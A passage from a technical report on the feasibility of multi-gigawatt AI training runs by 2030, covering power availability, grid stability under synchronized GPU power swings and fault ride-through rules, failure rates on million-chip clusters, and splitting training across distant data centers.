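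But a factory can't always produce more within four years, even with extra money. Most of the disagreement is about how quickly supply can respond, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed.

NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of US data center capacity planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellations, and attributes this to shortages of power equipment. This is strong evidence that shortages affect many projects, but weaker evidence that power is limiting AI as a whole, because Uptime Institute expects half of all large proposals to fail for various reasons. If the rest of the capacity planned for 2026 opened on time, it would add about 6 GW in one year, more than the 5 GW that EPRI estimated for all US AI data centers in mid-2025.

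The memory shortage and the rise in GPU rental prices in 2026 support Epoch AI's position. If developers had no power for more chips, they would have less reason to compete for them. Colossus 2 and New Carlisle also each passed 1 GW in 2026, so the best-prepared developers could still get power at that scale.

The outlook for PJM has also become less alarming, though the reasons aren't clear. In November, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that PJM may buy as little as 630 MW of emergency generating capacity, down from a planned 6,800 MW, because utilities lowered their forecasts of demand from large users. The utilities may have removed speculative projects, in which case the expected shortage was overstated. But they may also have concluded that some real projects would open late for lack of power. S&P Global (2026) reports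 that more than 200 GW of new power plants and storage qualified for PJM's latest round of studies. At past completion rates of about 13 percent, only around 26 GW would open, much of it after 2030.

For AI in general, the events of 2026 fit Epoch AI's view better than the view that limits on power will stop growth. A 3 GW run by 2030 is a harder test. Unless the developer links several sites, the run needs more power in one place than any site has today. A one-year delay would hardly matter to the long-term progress of AI, but it could push the run past the deadline.

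Turbine reservations, gas pipeline contracts and air permits should reveal plans for a multi-gigawatt campus before satellite images do. Large turbines and transformers now take four or five years to arrive, much longer than the data center takes to build. To open a 3 GW campus in 2030, a developer that breaks ground in 2028 would need either equipment that it or another buyer had ordered by 2026 or a large number of smaller machines.

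## Power swings during training and the stability of the grid

Even a utility with 4 GW to spare may hesitate to connect a load that can change by hundreds of megawatts within a second. A short circuit miles away could also make the whole site switch to backup power at once. Both problems have remedies that seem cheap next to a $180 billion cluster, but nobody has yet shown that they work for a run of several gigawatts.

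### Why the chips swing together

In a training run, each chip works on its share of a step, exchanges results with the others and waits for the slowest to finish, because they are all updating the same model. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), a team from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, measured how this affects the power draw of a large job. A GPU draws close to its rated power while it calculates, but its draw can fall almost to the idle level while it exchanges results. Each cycle lasts from about one second to a few tens of seconds. Most of the fluctuation in their recording lies between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second.

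Papers describe the pattern of power swings differently. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) distinguishes short dips, bursts of work separated by idle intervals, and a steady square wave, sometimes with a faster ripple of 5 to 30 Hz on top. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes a brief spike in power when the chips exchange results. In all these accounts, the chips change their power draw at the same moment.

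The same number of chips would be much easier for the grid to supply if they ran separate jobs. Suppose a campus runs 100 unrelated jobs, each swinging by 13 MW. The peaks of some jobs coincide with the troughs of others, so the total typically varies by about √100 × 13, or 130 MW. If the same chips all train one model, the swings add up to 1,300 MW. Separate jobs might still synchronize under some conditions. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) examines one possible cause, a shared power limit that slows several jobs when their combined demand gets too high.

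Splitting one run between campuses makes the power swing at each campus smaller, but power use at the campuses still rises and falls on the same cycle. If the campuses connect to the same grid, their swings can add up.

Larger jumps happen when a run starts, crashes or pauses for a checkpoint, which saves the model's state so that a failure doesn't destroy all the progress. Nvidia says power plants may need between 1 and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. After a crash, they briefly generate more power than is being used.

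### Scaling a swing to 4 GW

Choukse and colleagues report that the power of a single data center can swing by tens of megawatts. EPRI puts the largest training runs of early 2025 at 150 MW. A 30 MW swing in a data center of that size would be 20% of its power, and 20% of a 4 GW run is 800 MW.

An estimate based on the chips is higher. In the GB200 breakdown, GPUs account for about 1.6 GW of a 4 GW facility. If all of them fell from full power to 20%, demand would drop by 1.3 GW, a third of the total.

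Both figures may be too high. Developers can overlap calculation with communication so that chips wait less, and small differences in timing between distant halls would make the swing less abrupt. Cooling equipment responds too slowly for its power use to follow each training step. In reinforcement learning, many of the chips generate text in smaller groups that don't have to keep pace with each other, so a run that reaches 4 GW mainly by adding such chips would swing much less than a pretraining run. But larger clusters can spend more of their time exchanging results, which would make the dips longer. A site's designers should therefore treat a swing of 1.3 GW as a demanding case to prepare for.

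### Oscillations that match natural frequencies

Generators and power lines have natural frequencies, like a playground swing, and small pushes at the right rhythm can build up a large movement. In a simple model, a push at exactly the natural frequency produces a response 1/(2ζ) times as large as a steady push would, where ζ is the damping ratio, a measure of how quickly the movement dies away. At a damping ratio of 5 percent, the response is ten times as large.

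Choukse and colleagues describe three ranges in which this can happen.

| Frequency | What oscillates |
|---|---|
| Below 1 Hz | Distant regions of the grid, joined by long lines |
| 1 to 2.5 Hz | Generators in the same plant or in plants close together |
| 7 Hz to well over 100 Hz | The shafts that join turbines to generators |

Training makes power demand swing at frequencies within the two lower ranges. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida started an oscillation in the eastern grid that stopped only when operators took the plant out of service. The plant's own output swung by about 200 MW, and the event caused no serious disruption. In the demanding case, the power drawn by a 4 GW run would swing by more than six times as much.

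Slow power swings can also contain the frequencies at which turbine shafts twist. A square wave is the sum of smooth waves at its basic frequency and at odd multiples of it, and the wave at n times the basic frequency is 1/n as strong as the basic one. If a run's draw follows a square wave that swings by 1.3 GW at 0.4 Hz, the smooth wave at 35 times that frequency, or 14 Hz, measures about 47 MW from peak to trough. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), power supplies make each change in a facility's draw take about 50 milliseconds or longer. That reduces the 14 Hz wave to about 17 MW.

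Even swings of that size may damage a nearby generator, because its shaft can crack from fatigue if it twists slightly too far millions of times. ERCOT (2026) simulated swings of 5 to 25 MW throughout the Texas high-voltage network and checked whether they would exceed the endurance limits of existing generators. Larger swings exceeded the limits at significantly more power stations.

The field evidence is thinner. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reports that Dominion, the utility that serves northern Virginia's data centers, recorded a regular 0.40 Hz cycle that engineers first mistook for grid instability. Dominion also recorded an oscillation at nearly 15 Hz for about two hours, but it came from a data center's backup power equipment, not training. In Texas, Yazdanpanah (2025) presented a recording of a large load that swung by about 50 MW at 23 Hz, but offered only speculation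 about the cause. These records show that data centers can disturb the grid at dangerous frequencies, but none shows a training run damaging a generator.

An off-grid site needs batteries, or chips with a smoother power draw, even more than a grid-connected one does. A large grid spreads a power swing over hundreds of generators, but the 14 turbines in the earlier example would have to absorb all of it. Each turbine's output would have to change by more than 90 MW every second or two, which is too fast for a gas turbine.

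### The Virginia event of July 2024

The other danger is that the whole load disappears. On July 10, 2024, a device protecting a power line from lightning failed in northern Virginia and caused a short circuit. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's grids, describes what followed in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

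After a short circuit, automatic switches disconnect the line for a moment and then try to reconnect it, in case the cause has gone. The switches worked as intended here, but this line had a permanent fault, so each attempt caused another short circuit, for a total of six in 82 seconds. Each time, nearby voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal for no more than 66 milliseconds.

The data centers' batteries could cover such short interruptions, but many sites had a control that switched them to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of the roughly 1,500 MW lost in total disconnected at that moment. This load stayed off the grid for hours because staff had to reconnect it by hand.

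With less demand, generators sped up and the grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 Hz. Voltage rose to 7 percent above normal because the lines were carrying less power. Operators switched off capacitors, which raise local voltage, and the grid recovered without damage.

The unplanned switch to backup generators on PJM's grid in July 2026, mentioned earlier, was much larger. On July 22 a wire pulled loose from a connector in northern Virginia, and about 3,800 MW of load left the grid in two waves, according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). The first wave, of 2,970 MW, raised the voltage so much that a further 1,099 MW disconnected. Frequency reached 60.092 Hz, and operators restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes. PJM calls it the largest such event in its history. The second wave is more worrying because it shows how the loss of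 one large load can trigger the loss of others.

### Comparing 4 GW with what grids can lose

If a 4 GW training site disconnected at full power, the grid would lose slightly more load than in the 2026 event, all from a single customer. The two Virginia events suggest that frequency in the eastern grid would rise to between 60.10 and 60.13 Hz. The grid could probably absorb that, although high voltage near the site might be harder to control.

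Texas has a much smaller grid, which can tolerate less sudden loss of load. ERCOT has identified 3,200 MW as the most load it can suddenly lose while keeping frequency stable, and its study of critical locations used a lower threshold of 2,600 MW to identify them (ERCOT, 2025). Losing a 4 GW site would exceed the 3,200 MW limit by a quarter. Losing a 3 GW site would fall just under it, but the fault that disconnected the site could also disconnect other data centers nearby.

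NERC says grid operators have traditionally planned for the sudden loss of large power plants, not of large customers. ERCOT has found four groups of large loads that could each exceed 3,200 MW if they used their full approved capacity. All four currently draw less than that, but ERCOT may have to limit their operation if they start to exceed it. A developer in Texas could therefore build a 4 GW site and not be allowed to run it at full power unless the site can stay connected through faults.

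The chips in a single training run work in sync, so if a fault stops one building, the chips in the others soon go idle waiting for its results. The grid first loses that building's load and then most of the load from the remaining GPUs.

### Smoothing the swings

The simplest remedy is to run extra computation on the chips when they would otherwise be idle. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that monitors each GPU and starts multiplying matrices whenever its activity drops. It can keep power at up to 100 percent of the rated level, and it slows training by less than 5 percent. But the extra work wastes electricity, the monitoring occupies processors that training may need, and a fault in Firefly can crash the run.

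Nvidia built a similar function into the GB200. The operator sets a minimum power for each GPU and a limit on how fast its draw can rise or fall. When work stops, the chip keeps using power for a set time before ramping down. In a simulation based on a real training job, setting the minimum at 90 percent of rated power raised energy use by 10.5 percent. For a 4 GW run lasting 100 days, the extra electricity would cost about $100 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than 1 percent of the run's $12 billion cost. Peak power would stay about the same.

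The minimum can't go above 90 percent on the GB200, and the chips can briefly exceed their rated power by 10 percent, so the GPUs in a 4 GW run could still swing by 160 to 330 MW. That is far more than ERCOT's draft limit would allow. *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit Discussion* (Zhang and Rose, 2026) proposes that a large data center's power vary by no more than 10 MW within any five seconds, counting frequencies from 0.1 to 55 Hz. If the limit applied to a 4 GW campus as a whole, the campus would have to keep its power steady to within 0.25 percent. Smoothing would have to remove more than 99 percent of the swing in the 1.3 GW case.

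Energy storage can make the power draw steadier without wasting much electricity. Batteries or capacitors charge while the chips wait and discharge while they calculate. For a 1.3 GW swing that repeats every five seconds, they have to supply or absorb 650 MW for 2.5 seconds at a time. That takes only about 450 kilowatt-hours, or 0.3 watt-hours per GPU. Choukse and colleagues favor putting the storage in each rack, so that the swings don't reach equipment elsewhere in the building.

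If power plants take half an hour to adjust to a 1.3 GW change when a run starts or crashes, storage has to cover about 325 megawatt-hours, 700 times as much as in one ordinary cycle. Rack storage of that size would be expensive and take up too much space, so the GPUs' ramp limits or a large battery outside the building would have to smooth the change. The table compares these remedies, using the battery price of $200 per kilowatt-hour assumed earlier.

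| Remedy | Rough cost for a 4 GW, 100-day run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filler work in software | Up to $600 million in lost computing, plus electricity | Can crash the run |
| Minimum power set in the GPU | $100 million in electricity | Still allows swings of 160 to 330 MW |
| Storage in the racks | Extra hardware in every rack | Too small for starts and crashes |
| 1.3 GW battery at the site, with one hour of storage | $260 million to buy | Equipment inside the site still sees the swings |

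Choukse and colleagues recommend combining smoothing in the GPU with rack storage, and adding larger batteries for bigger sites. They also suggest monitoring the site's power for dangerous frequencies, so that operators can slow or disconnect some of the chips if the other measures fail. Developers could instead train with less synchronization, but that can make the model worse. Even using every remedy in the table would probably cost only around 1 percent of the cluster's price. Meeting a limit as strict as 10 MW is harder because of the engineering than because of the cost of the equipment.

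### Requirements to stay connected

The sudden loss of a site calls for a different remedy. Equipment has to stay connected during a short disturbance, which engineers call "riding through" a fault. Sometimes this only requires new settings. For example, a data center might have stayed on the grid in 2024 if it had been set not to count voltage dips. Other sites may need new equipment because their backup systems switch to a flywheel at once and staff have to reconnect the load by hand.

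Texas has gone furthest in regulating how large data centers respond to voltage dips. State regulators approved rules on July 9, 2026, which are described in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026). A large data center must stay connected for at least 150 milliseconds if voltage falls below 35 percent of normal, and for at least two seconds if it falls to between 80 and 90 percent. Within two seconds of the voltage recovering, the data center must draw at least 90 percent as much power from the grid as it did before the dip. Each of the 2024 dips in Virginia, taken on its own, was short enough that these rules would have required a data center to stay connected.

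A training run could have difficulty meeting the two-second rule. If a dip crashes the run, the chips go idle, and restarting takes much longer than two seconds. The site would then have to keep up its power draw with filler work or by charging batteries, even though its equipment had stayed connected.

Sites that were operating by November 14, 2025, or had met certain conditions by then, are exempt, but most campuses that matter for a 2030 run will have to comply. If a site fails, its owner has to find and fix the cause, and ERCOT can disconnect the site in the meantime if it poses an imminent risk. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reports that technology companies say the rules could cost them billions of dollars. The companies have a reason to emphasize the cost, and a billion dollars would be less than 1 percent of the price of a 4 GW cluster.

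National rules are less advanced. In May, NERC's alert *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) asked grid companies to take seven actions, including modeling data centers better, testing them before they open and installing fault recorders on site. NERC can't penalize companies that ignore the alert. In July, six days before the larger Virginia event, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of the year.

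The proposed standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). They would apply to computing sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above. NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). But Wharton says this first set covers matters such as connection requirements and data for computer models, and leaves out minimum requirements for riding through faults. NERC expects to add those requirements in 2027.

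Other grid operators are writing their own rules. The Southwest Power Pool has developed ride-through requirements and a special study process for large loads (Baker, Davis and Henderson, 2026). MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest, has proposed separate requirements for data centers (Howland, 2026, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*).

A developer that orders equipment in early 2027 for a 2030 site may therefore have to choose its backup systems before it knows the national requirements. The Texas rules are the best available guide. Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* reports that a draft NERC white paper recommends them as the baseline for the rest of the continent. A site that meets them and has enough storage to add more smoothing later is less likely to need an expensive rebuild just before its largest run.

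## Running one training job across millions of chips and distant sites

A developer with enough chips and power for a 4 GW run still has to coordinate around a million chips training one model so that they don't spend most of their time waiting for each other. At that scale a chip fails every few minutes, and the chips may be on campuses hundreds of kilometers apart. Known methods can probably handle both the failures and the distance, but the largest published test used about 100,000 chips.

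### Splitting a model between chips

In each training step, the chips process a batch of data, calculate the gradient (a list of proposed changes to the parameters) and update the model. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to divide this work.

| Method | What developers divide | When chips have to communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch, with a copy of the model for each share | Once per update |
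| Pipeline parallelism | The model's layers | When data pass from one group of layers to the next |
| Tensor parallelism | Each matrix multiplication | Several times in every layer |
| Expert parallelism | "Experts", parts of a layer that each process only some tokens | Usually after every layer |

Large runs combine these methods. Splitting the layers has a drawback, because the last group of chips has nothing to do until the data have passed through all the earlier layers. Engineers therefore cut the batch into smaller pieces that follow each other through the model. With N groups of layers and m pieces, the chips are idle for this share of the time:

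idle share = (N − 1) / (N − 1 + m)

With eight groups, the chips are idle 88 percent of the time if the batch is processed whole, but only 10 percent if engineers split it into 63 pieces. Newer schedules fill nearly all of the idle time with parts of the gradient calculation that can be done later.

Engineers choose how to divide a training run partly by the distance between chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a Meta network that joins several nearby buildings. A message between two buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack, so Meta keeps each copy of the model inside one building, and the copies exchange gradients between buildings. This approach, called data parallelism, is also the natural choice for sites much farther apart, because the copies only have to communicate once per update.

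### Why batch size limits the number of chips

Extra chips speed up a run only if each batch contains enough data to keep them busy. If 1.5 million chips shared a batch of 4 million tokens evenly, each would get fewer than three. An H100 can do about 300 8-bit multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, so it has to multiply matrices of roughly 900 rows and columns to stay fully busy. If 1,000 chips shared each copy of the model, each group would get about 2,700 tokens, but the chips in it would have to exchange results in every layer.

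Larger batches help up to a point. The gradient is an estimate from a sample of the data, and more tokens make it more precise, but beyond a certain size the extra precision hardly improves the update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use this approximation:

improvement per update = maximum improvement / (1 + B / b)

Here b is the batch size and B is the critical batch size, where the benefit of more data starts to level off. A batch of size B gives half the maximum improvement. A batch ten times as large gives 91 percent of the maximum, so ten times the computation yields less than twice the improvement.

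Researchers disagree about how fast B grows as models improve. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows with the sixth root of training computation, but they also consider DeepSeek's finding that it grows with roughly the cube root. If computation increased a millionfold, the usable batch would grow tenfold under the first rule and about a hundredfold under the second.

### The latency limit

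A run also has a minimum duration, however many chips it uses. Each update depends on the previous one, and within an update the data have to pass through the layers in order, forward and then back. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that each matrix multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including the time to start the calculation and exchange the results. A model with 100 blocks of layers needs at least 400 multiplications in sequence for each update, which take at least 3.6 milliseconds.

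About 2.2 billion such updates fit in three months. With 4 million tokens in each, the model could train on roughly 9 × 10^15 tokens. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model that could finish training in that time would have 440 trillion parameters and take about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Epoch AI's 2024 range for this limit, 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 FLOP, assumes a run of up to nine months and an initial batch of 60 million tokens, but also longer delays between servers.

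Chips become less efficient well before a run reaches that limit, because they spend more time moving data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs on H100s and recorded the size at which utilization fell below 80 percent of what a single chip can sustain. The table compares their results with two versions of a 4 GW run.

| Run or limit | FLOP |
|---|---|
| 4 GW of GB200 racks for 100 days | 2 × 10^28 |
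| H100 utilization falls, if the model uses all its parameters for each token | 2 × 10^28 |
| H100 utilization falls, if it uses only some of them | 7 × 10^28 |
| 4 GW for longer, on the chips Epoch AI expected for 2030 | 1.3 × 10^29 |
| Latency limit, Epoch AI | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |
| Latency limit, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | 2 × 10^31 |

Both versions of the 4 GW run are at least 20 times smaller than the lowest estimate of the latency limit. They are much closer to the sizes at which utilization falls, but a developer can raise those thresholds. In the simplified formula, the threshold grows with the square of the run's length, so training for seven months instead of three would raise it from 2 × 10^28 to about 10^29 FLOP. Faster connections would also raise the threshold, to 4 × 10^29 FLOP if every H100 could communicate as quickly as the eight inside one server. Nvidia has extended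 fast connections to all 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack, although faster chips also need faster networks to stay busy.

The threshold depends even more on batch size. Under DeepSeek's rule, the threshold would be 3 × 10^33 FLOP, far above any run planned for 2030. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that optimistic. Their simulation also assumes that chips never fail.

### A failure every few minutes

If chips fail independently, a simple formula gives the average time between interruptions:

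time between interruptions = average time before one chip fails / number of chips

Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, that is one interruption per 83,000 GPU-hours. This rate agrees with the one per 80,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours that *FFTrainer* (2025) gives for most commodity GPUs. But Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a 100,000-GPU job fails every 18 minutes, which is one failure per 30,000 GPU-hours. The larger cluster may have had more kinds of failure, so the table uses both rates.

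| GPUs in the run | At 83,000 GPU-hours per failure | At 30,000 GPU-hours per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000, about as many as Llama 3 used | 5.2 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 100,000 | 50 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 0.9 million, or 4 GW of Rubin | 5.5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 1.5 million, or 4 GW of GB200 | 3.3 minutes | 1.2 minutes |

Hardware caused 78 percent of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. High-bandwidth memory was the most common source, at 23 percent. Rubin GPUs are larger and carry more memory than H100s, so they may fail more often than assumed in the table.

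Silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong numbers without stopping, is the hardest kind of fault to deal with. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3. At the same rate per GPU, a 4 GW run would have one such interruption every two to four hours. In the 32,000-GPU job, Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted data and other numerical errors to seven machines, but finding the cause took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped to huge values.

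### Keeping the run going

In ordinary training, a single failure stops every chip. The developer replaces the faulty machine, and the whole cluster reloads the last checkpoint. At about 100,000 GPUs, Meta needed up to ten minutes to restart. Failures came every 18 minutes, so only eight minutes of each 18, or 44 percent, went to training. A 4 GW run that restarted this way would make almost no progress, because the next failure would usually come before the restart was complete.

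Meta's method restarts only the copy of the model that contains the faulty chip. The cluster holds 10 to 20 copies, and the others keep training. The recovering copy fetches the current parameters from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero to its first update, which brings it back in sync with the others. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay per failure from ten minutes to three and raised the share of time spent on useful training to 80 percent. In experiments on 256 GPUs, the method had no significant effect on the finished model.

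Google uses a similar method. Its *Gemini 2.5* report (2025) describes hardware failures several times an hour. After each one, the system drops the affected group of chips and continues at about 97 percent of its normal speed, losing tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), the Gemini 2.5 run spent 93 percent of its time on useful training, compared with 97 percent for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) also reports 97 percent, over three months on 9,600 GPUs.

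Training runs on millions of chips have only been simulated. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated failures on up to 2.4 million chips and calculated the share of computing that went to useful work. Their own training method divides the chips into groups that train separately and combine their results without waiting for each other.

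| Response to a failure | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart everything | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Continue with fewer chips | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 8 separate groups | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 separate groups | 99% | 93% | 86% |

The simulation assumes that each chip fails once a year, or every 8,760 hours, which is a much higher failure rate than Meta's. At one failure per 30,000 GPU-hours, 1.5 million GPUs would fail about as often as 440,000 of the simulated chips. A run that continued with fewer chips would then keep 70 to 80 percent of its computing, and one with eight groups would keep about 95 percent. At Meta's lower failure rate, the shares would be roughly 88 and 98 percent. Failures would therefore lengthen a 100-day run by days or weeks but wouldn't prevent it.

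Another approach is to have several groups of chips process the same data, so that the run can continue if one group fails. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs that its version of this approach takes 40 to 50 percent less time than ordinary duplication. But it requires two to three times as much computation, which is hard to justify when a developer is short of power.

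### A 10 GW run across 23 sites

If no single campus can supply enough power, a developer can connect several. In its 2025 study of decentralized training, Epoch AI designed such a network for the hypothetical 10 GW run described earlier. It would place data centers beside 23 gas plants between Illinois, Pennsylvania and Georgia and join them in a ring with 4,800 km of optical fiber.

Each site keeps a copy of the 72-trillion-parameter model and processes a share of every batch in proportion to its computing capacity. Training on 2,000 trillion tokens, with 1.1 billion in each batch, takes about 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, the chips have to process a batch every 4.8 seconds.

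The sites then have to add up their gradients. Each site adds its own numbers to a partial sum and passes it on, and the completed sum then travels around the ring. Epoch AI's target for this is at most 250 milliseconds, or about 5 percent of the time needed to process a batch. Light takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer in fiber, so the ring adds 24 milliseconds of delay. The gradient has 72 trillion numbers of 16 bits each, or 1.15 petabits, where a petabit is a million gigabits. A connection of 6 petabits per second can send that in 190 milliseconds, so the whole exchange takes about 215 milliseconds.

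Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that a network with this capacity would cost $410 million, with $290 million for the fiber and its installation and $120 million for the switches. The computing sites would cost about a thousand times as much, at $45 billion per gigawatt.

That total seems to leave out the transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. The ring would need about 345,000 of them at 800 gigabits per second each. If a long-distance transceiver costs $10,000, they would add $3.5 billion. The network would then cost almost ten times Epoch AI's estimate, but still less than 1 percent of the whole cluster's price.

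### Testing the design

The batch of 1.1 billion tokens is the most important assumption. Epoch AI extrapolated it from research that found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. DeepSeek's largest batch for its V3 model was 63 million tokens. The table starts from that figure and shows how the 10 GW run would change under different rules for scaling it up. It assumes that the chips are idle while the sites exchange gradients.

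| Batch size | How it is obtained | Time per batch | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion tokens | Epoch AI's extrapolation | 4.8 seconds | 5% |
| 730 million | DeepSeek's batch, growing with the square root of data | 3.2 seconds | 7% |
| 320 million | DeepSeek's batch, growing with the sixth root of computation | 1.4 seconds | 16% |
| 63 million | DeepSeek's batch, unchanged | 0.27 seconds | 79% |

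Even with the cautious sixth-root rule, the run would last only 16 days longer. More bandwidth could reduce that extra time but not the 24-millisecond delay, which alone would add more than 5 percent with batches smaller than about 110 million tokens.

Epoch AI also assumes 30 percent utilization and treats coordination within each site as a solved problem. At 40 percent, the chips would finish each batch in 3.6 seconds and exchanging gradients would add 6 percent instead of 5, but the whole run would still be shorter. Utilization below 30 percent is the greater danger, because the 10 GW run is larger than the size at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect H100s to become less efficient on a model that uses all its parameters. A smaller critical batch would therefore slow the exchange between sites and leave the chips inside each site with too little work.

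The assumption about overlap, by contrast, is pessimistic. The chips calculate the gradient one layer at a time, starting from the last layer, so the sites can send the first results while the chips work on the rest. In a good implementation, much of the 215 milliseconds would add no time to training.

A 4 GW run would be easier to spread across sites. If the model and the data each shrink in proportion to the square root of the computation, the model would have about 45 trillion parameters and each batch would take 6 seconds. Exchanging gradients over the same network would take about 145 milliseconds, adding 2.4 percent to the time per batch. The developer could also use fewer sites and a shorter ring.

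### Synchronizing less often

Developers also need far less bandwidth if the sites communicate less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then average their total changes and apply the average to a shared model. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), sites can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the data they send by a factor of 500.

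The loss grows with the number of sites because the copies diverge between exchanges. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting training computation by a factor of 1.5. If the same pattern holds for other numbers of sites, the factor is 1.3 for four sites and 1.8 for 23. A 4 GW run on four sites would waste almost a quarter of its computing, worth nearly $3 billion if the run costs $12 billion. Fast fiber between those sites would probably cost less than $1 billion, and the developer could reuse it for later runs. A company that can afford a 4 GW run would therefore do better to buy the fiber, unless the loss turns out to be smaller.

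Newer results suggest it may be. Douillard and colleagues divide the model into 24 parts and exchange one part at every step, while training continues. They trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens twice, once in the ordinary way and once with eight separate groups of chips. The ordinary run averaged 70.1 on text tests and 58.7 on image tests, and the run with separate groups averaged 69.8 and 58.8. They got similar results for models of up to 9 billion parameters, but the model in the 10 GW design is thousands of times larger.

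The method also helps companies that have several kinds of chips. Douillard and colleagues combined two types of TPU that ran at different speeds. The chips did useful work 84 percent of the time when every group had to wait for the slowest, and 100 percent of the time when none had to wait. The model was about as good without waiting. The researchers also added groups of chips partway through a run, to imitate a company with spare capacity at night. Doubling the chips for half of the work cut the training time by 25 percent, whereas ordinary data parallelism gained nothing because reorganizing the run took too long. A developer using this method could borrow chips from inference whenever demand from users is low.

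According to *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, the occasional exchanges in earlier forms of DiLoCo still need a lot of bandwidth and can stall if one site is slow. The paper proposes letting the copies of the model agree only approximately, and tests the idea on models of up to a billion parameters.

### What developers have done so far

Google has split training runs across data centers since its first Gemini models. For Gemini Ultra, it kept each copy of the model within a large group of TPUs and used data parallelism between groups in different data centers, according to *Gemini* (2023). It did the same for Gemini 2.5, with several groups of 8,960 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the Gemini 2.5 run used 2 to 20 such groups and drew 20 to 200 MW, most likely around 40 MW. It suspects the buildings were close together, perhaps on one campus.

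Microsoft has built the most ambitious long-distance link. In November 2025 it announced that it had connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. TechInformed reports that the network includes 120,000 miles of fiber added within a year. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company manager describes several sites supporting a single training job. Microsoft's more technical *Infinite scale* (2025) instead emphasizes moving many kinds of work between sites to keep every GPU busy. The link makes a shared run possible, but the announcements are weak evidence that Microsoft or OpenAI has trained a frontier model across distant sites.

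The table gives some of the largest published examples.

| Example | Distance | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's test of partial restarts, 2026 | Nearby buildings | 98,000 GPUs |
| Gemini 2.5, 2025 | Several data centers, probably close together | Perhaps 18,000 to 180,000 TPUs |
| Nvidia's test, 2025 | Two data centers 1,000 km apart | 340 billion parameters |
| Google DeepMind's DiLoCo test, 2026 | Four US regions | 12 billion parameters |
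| Consilience, by the company Nous Research | Many sites, over the internet | 40 billion parameters |

If Meta's GPUs were H100s, its test drew around 150 MW, a twentieth of the power of a 3 GW run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) also lists GPT-4.5 as a run that used several data centers, but gives no chip count. Among tests that companies ran across their own sites, Google DeepMind's had the slowest links. They carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second (Google DeepMind, 2026), about a millionth of the bandwidth in the 23-site design.

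By the end of 2025, the largest training run over the public internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that the computation for such runs has grown 20-fold a year since 2020, but expects these runs to remain smaller than frontier runs this decade because volunteers and small companies can't gather enough chips.

### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread

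In reinforcement learning, most of the chips may never need to exchange gradients. They receive a copy of the model, use it to attempt problems, and send back text, which takes very little bandwidth. Only the chips that adjust the parameters need fast connections to each other.

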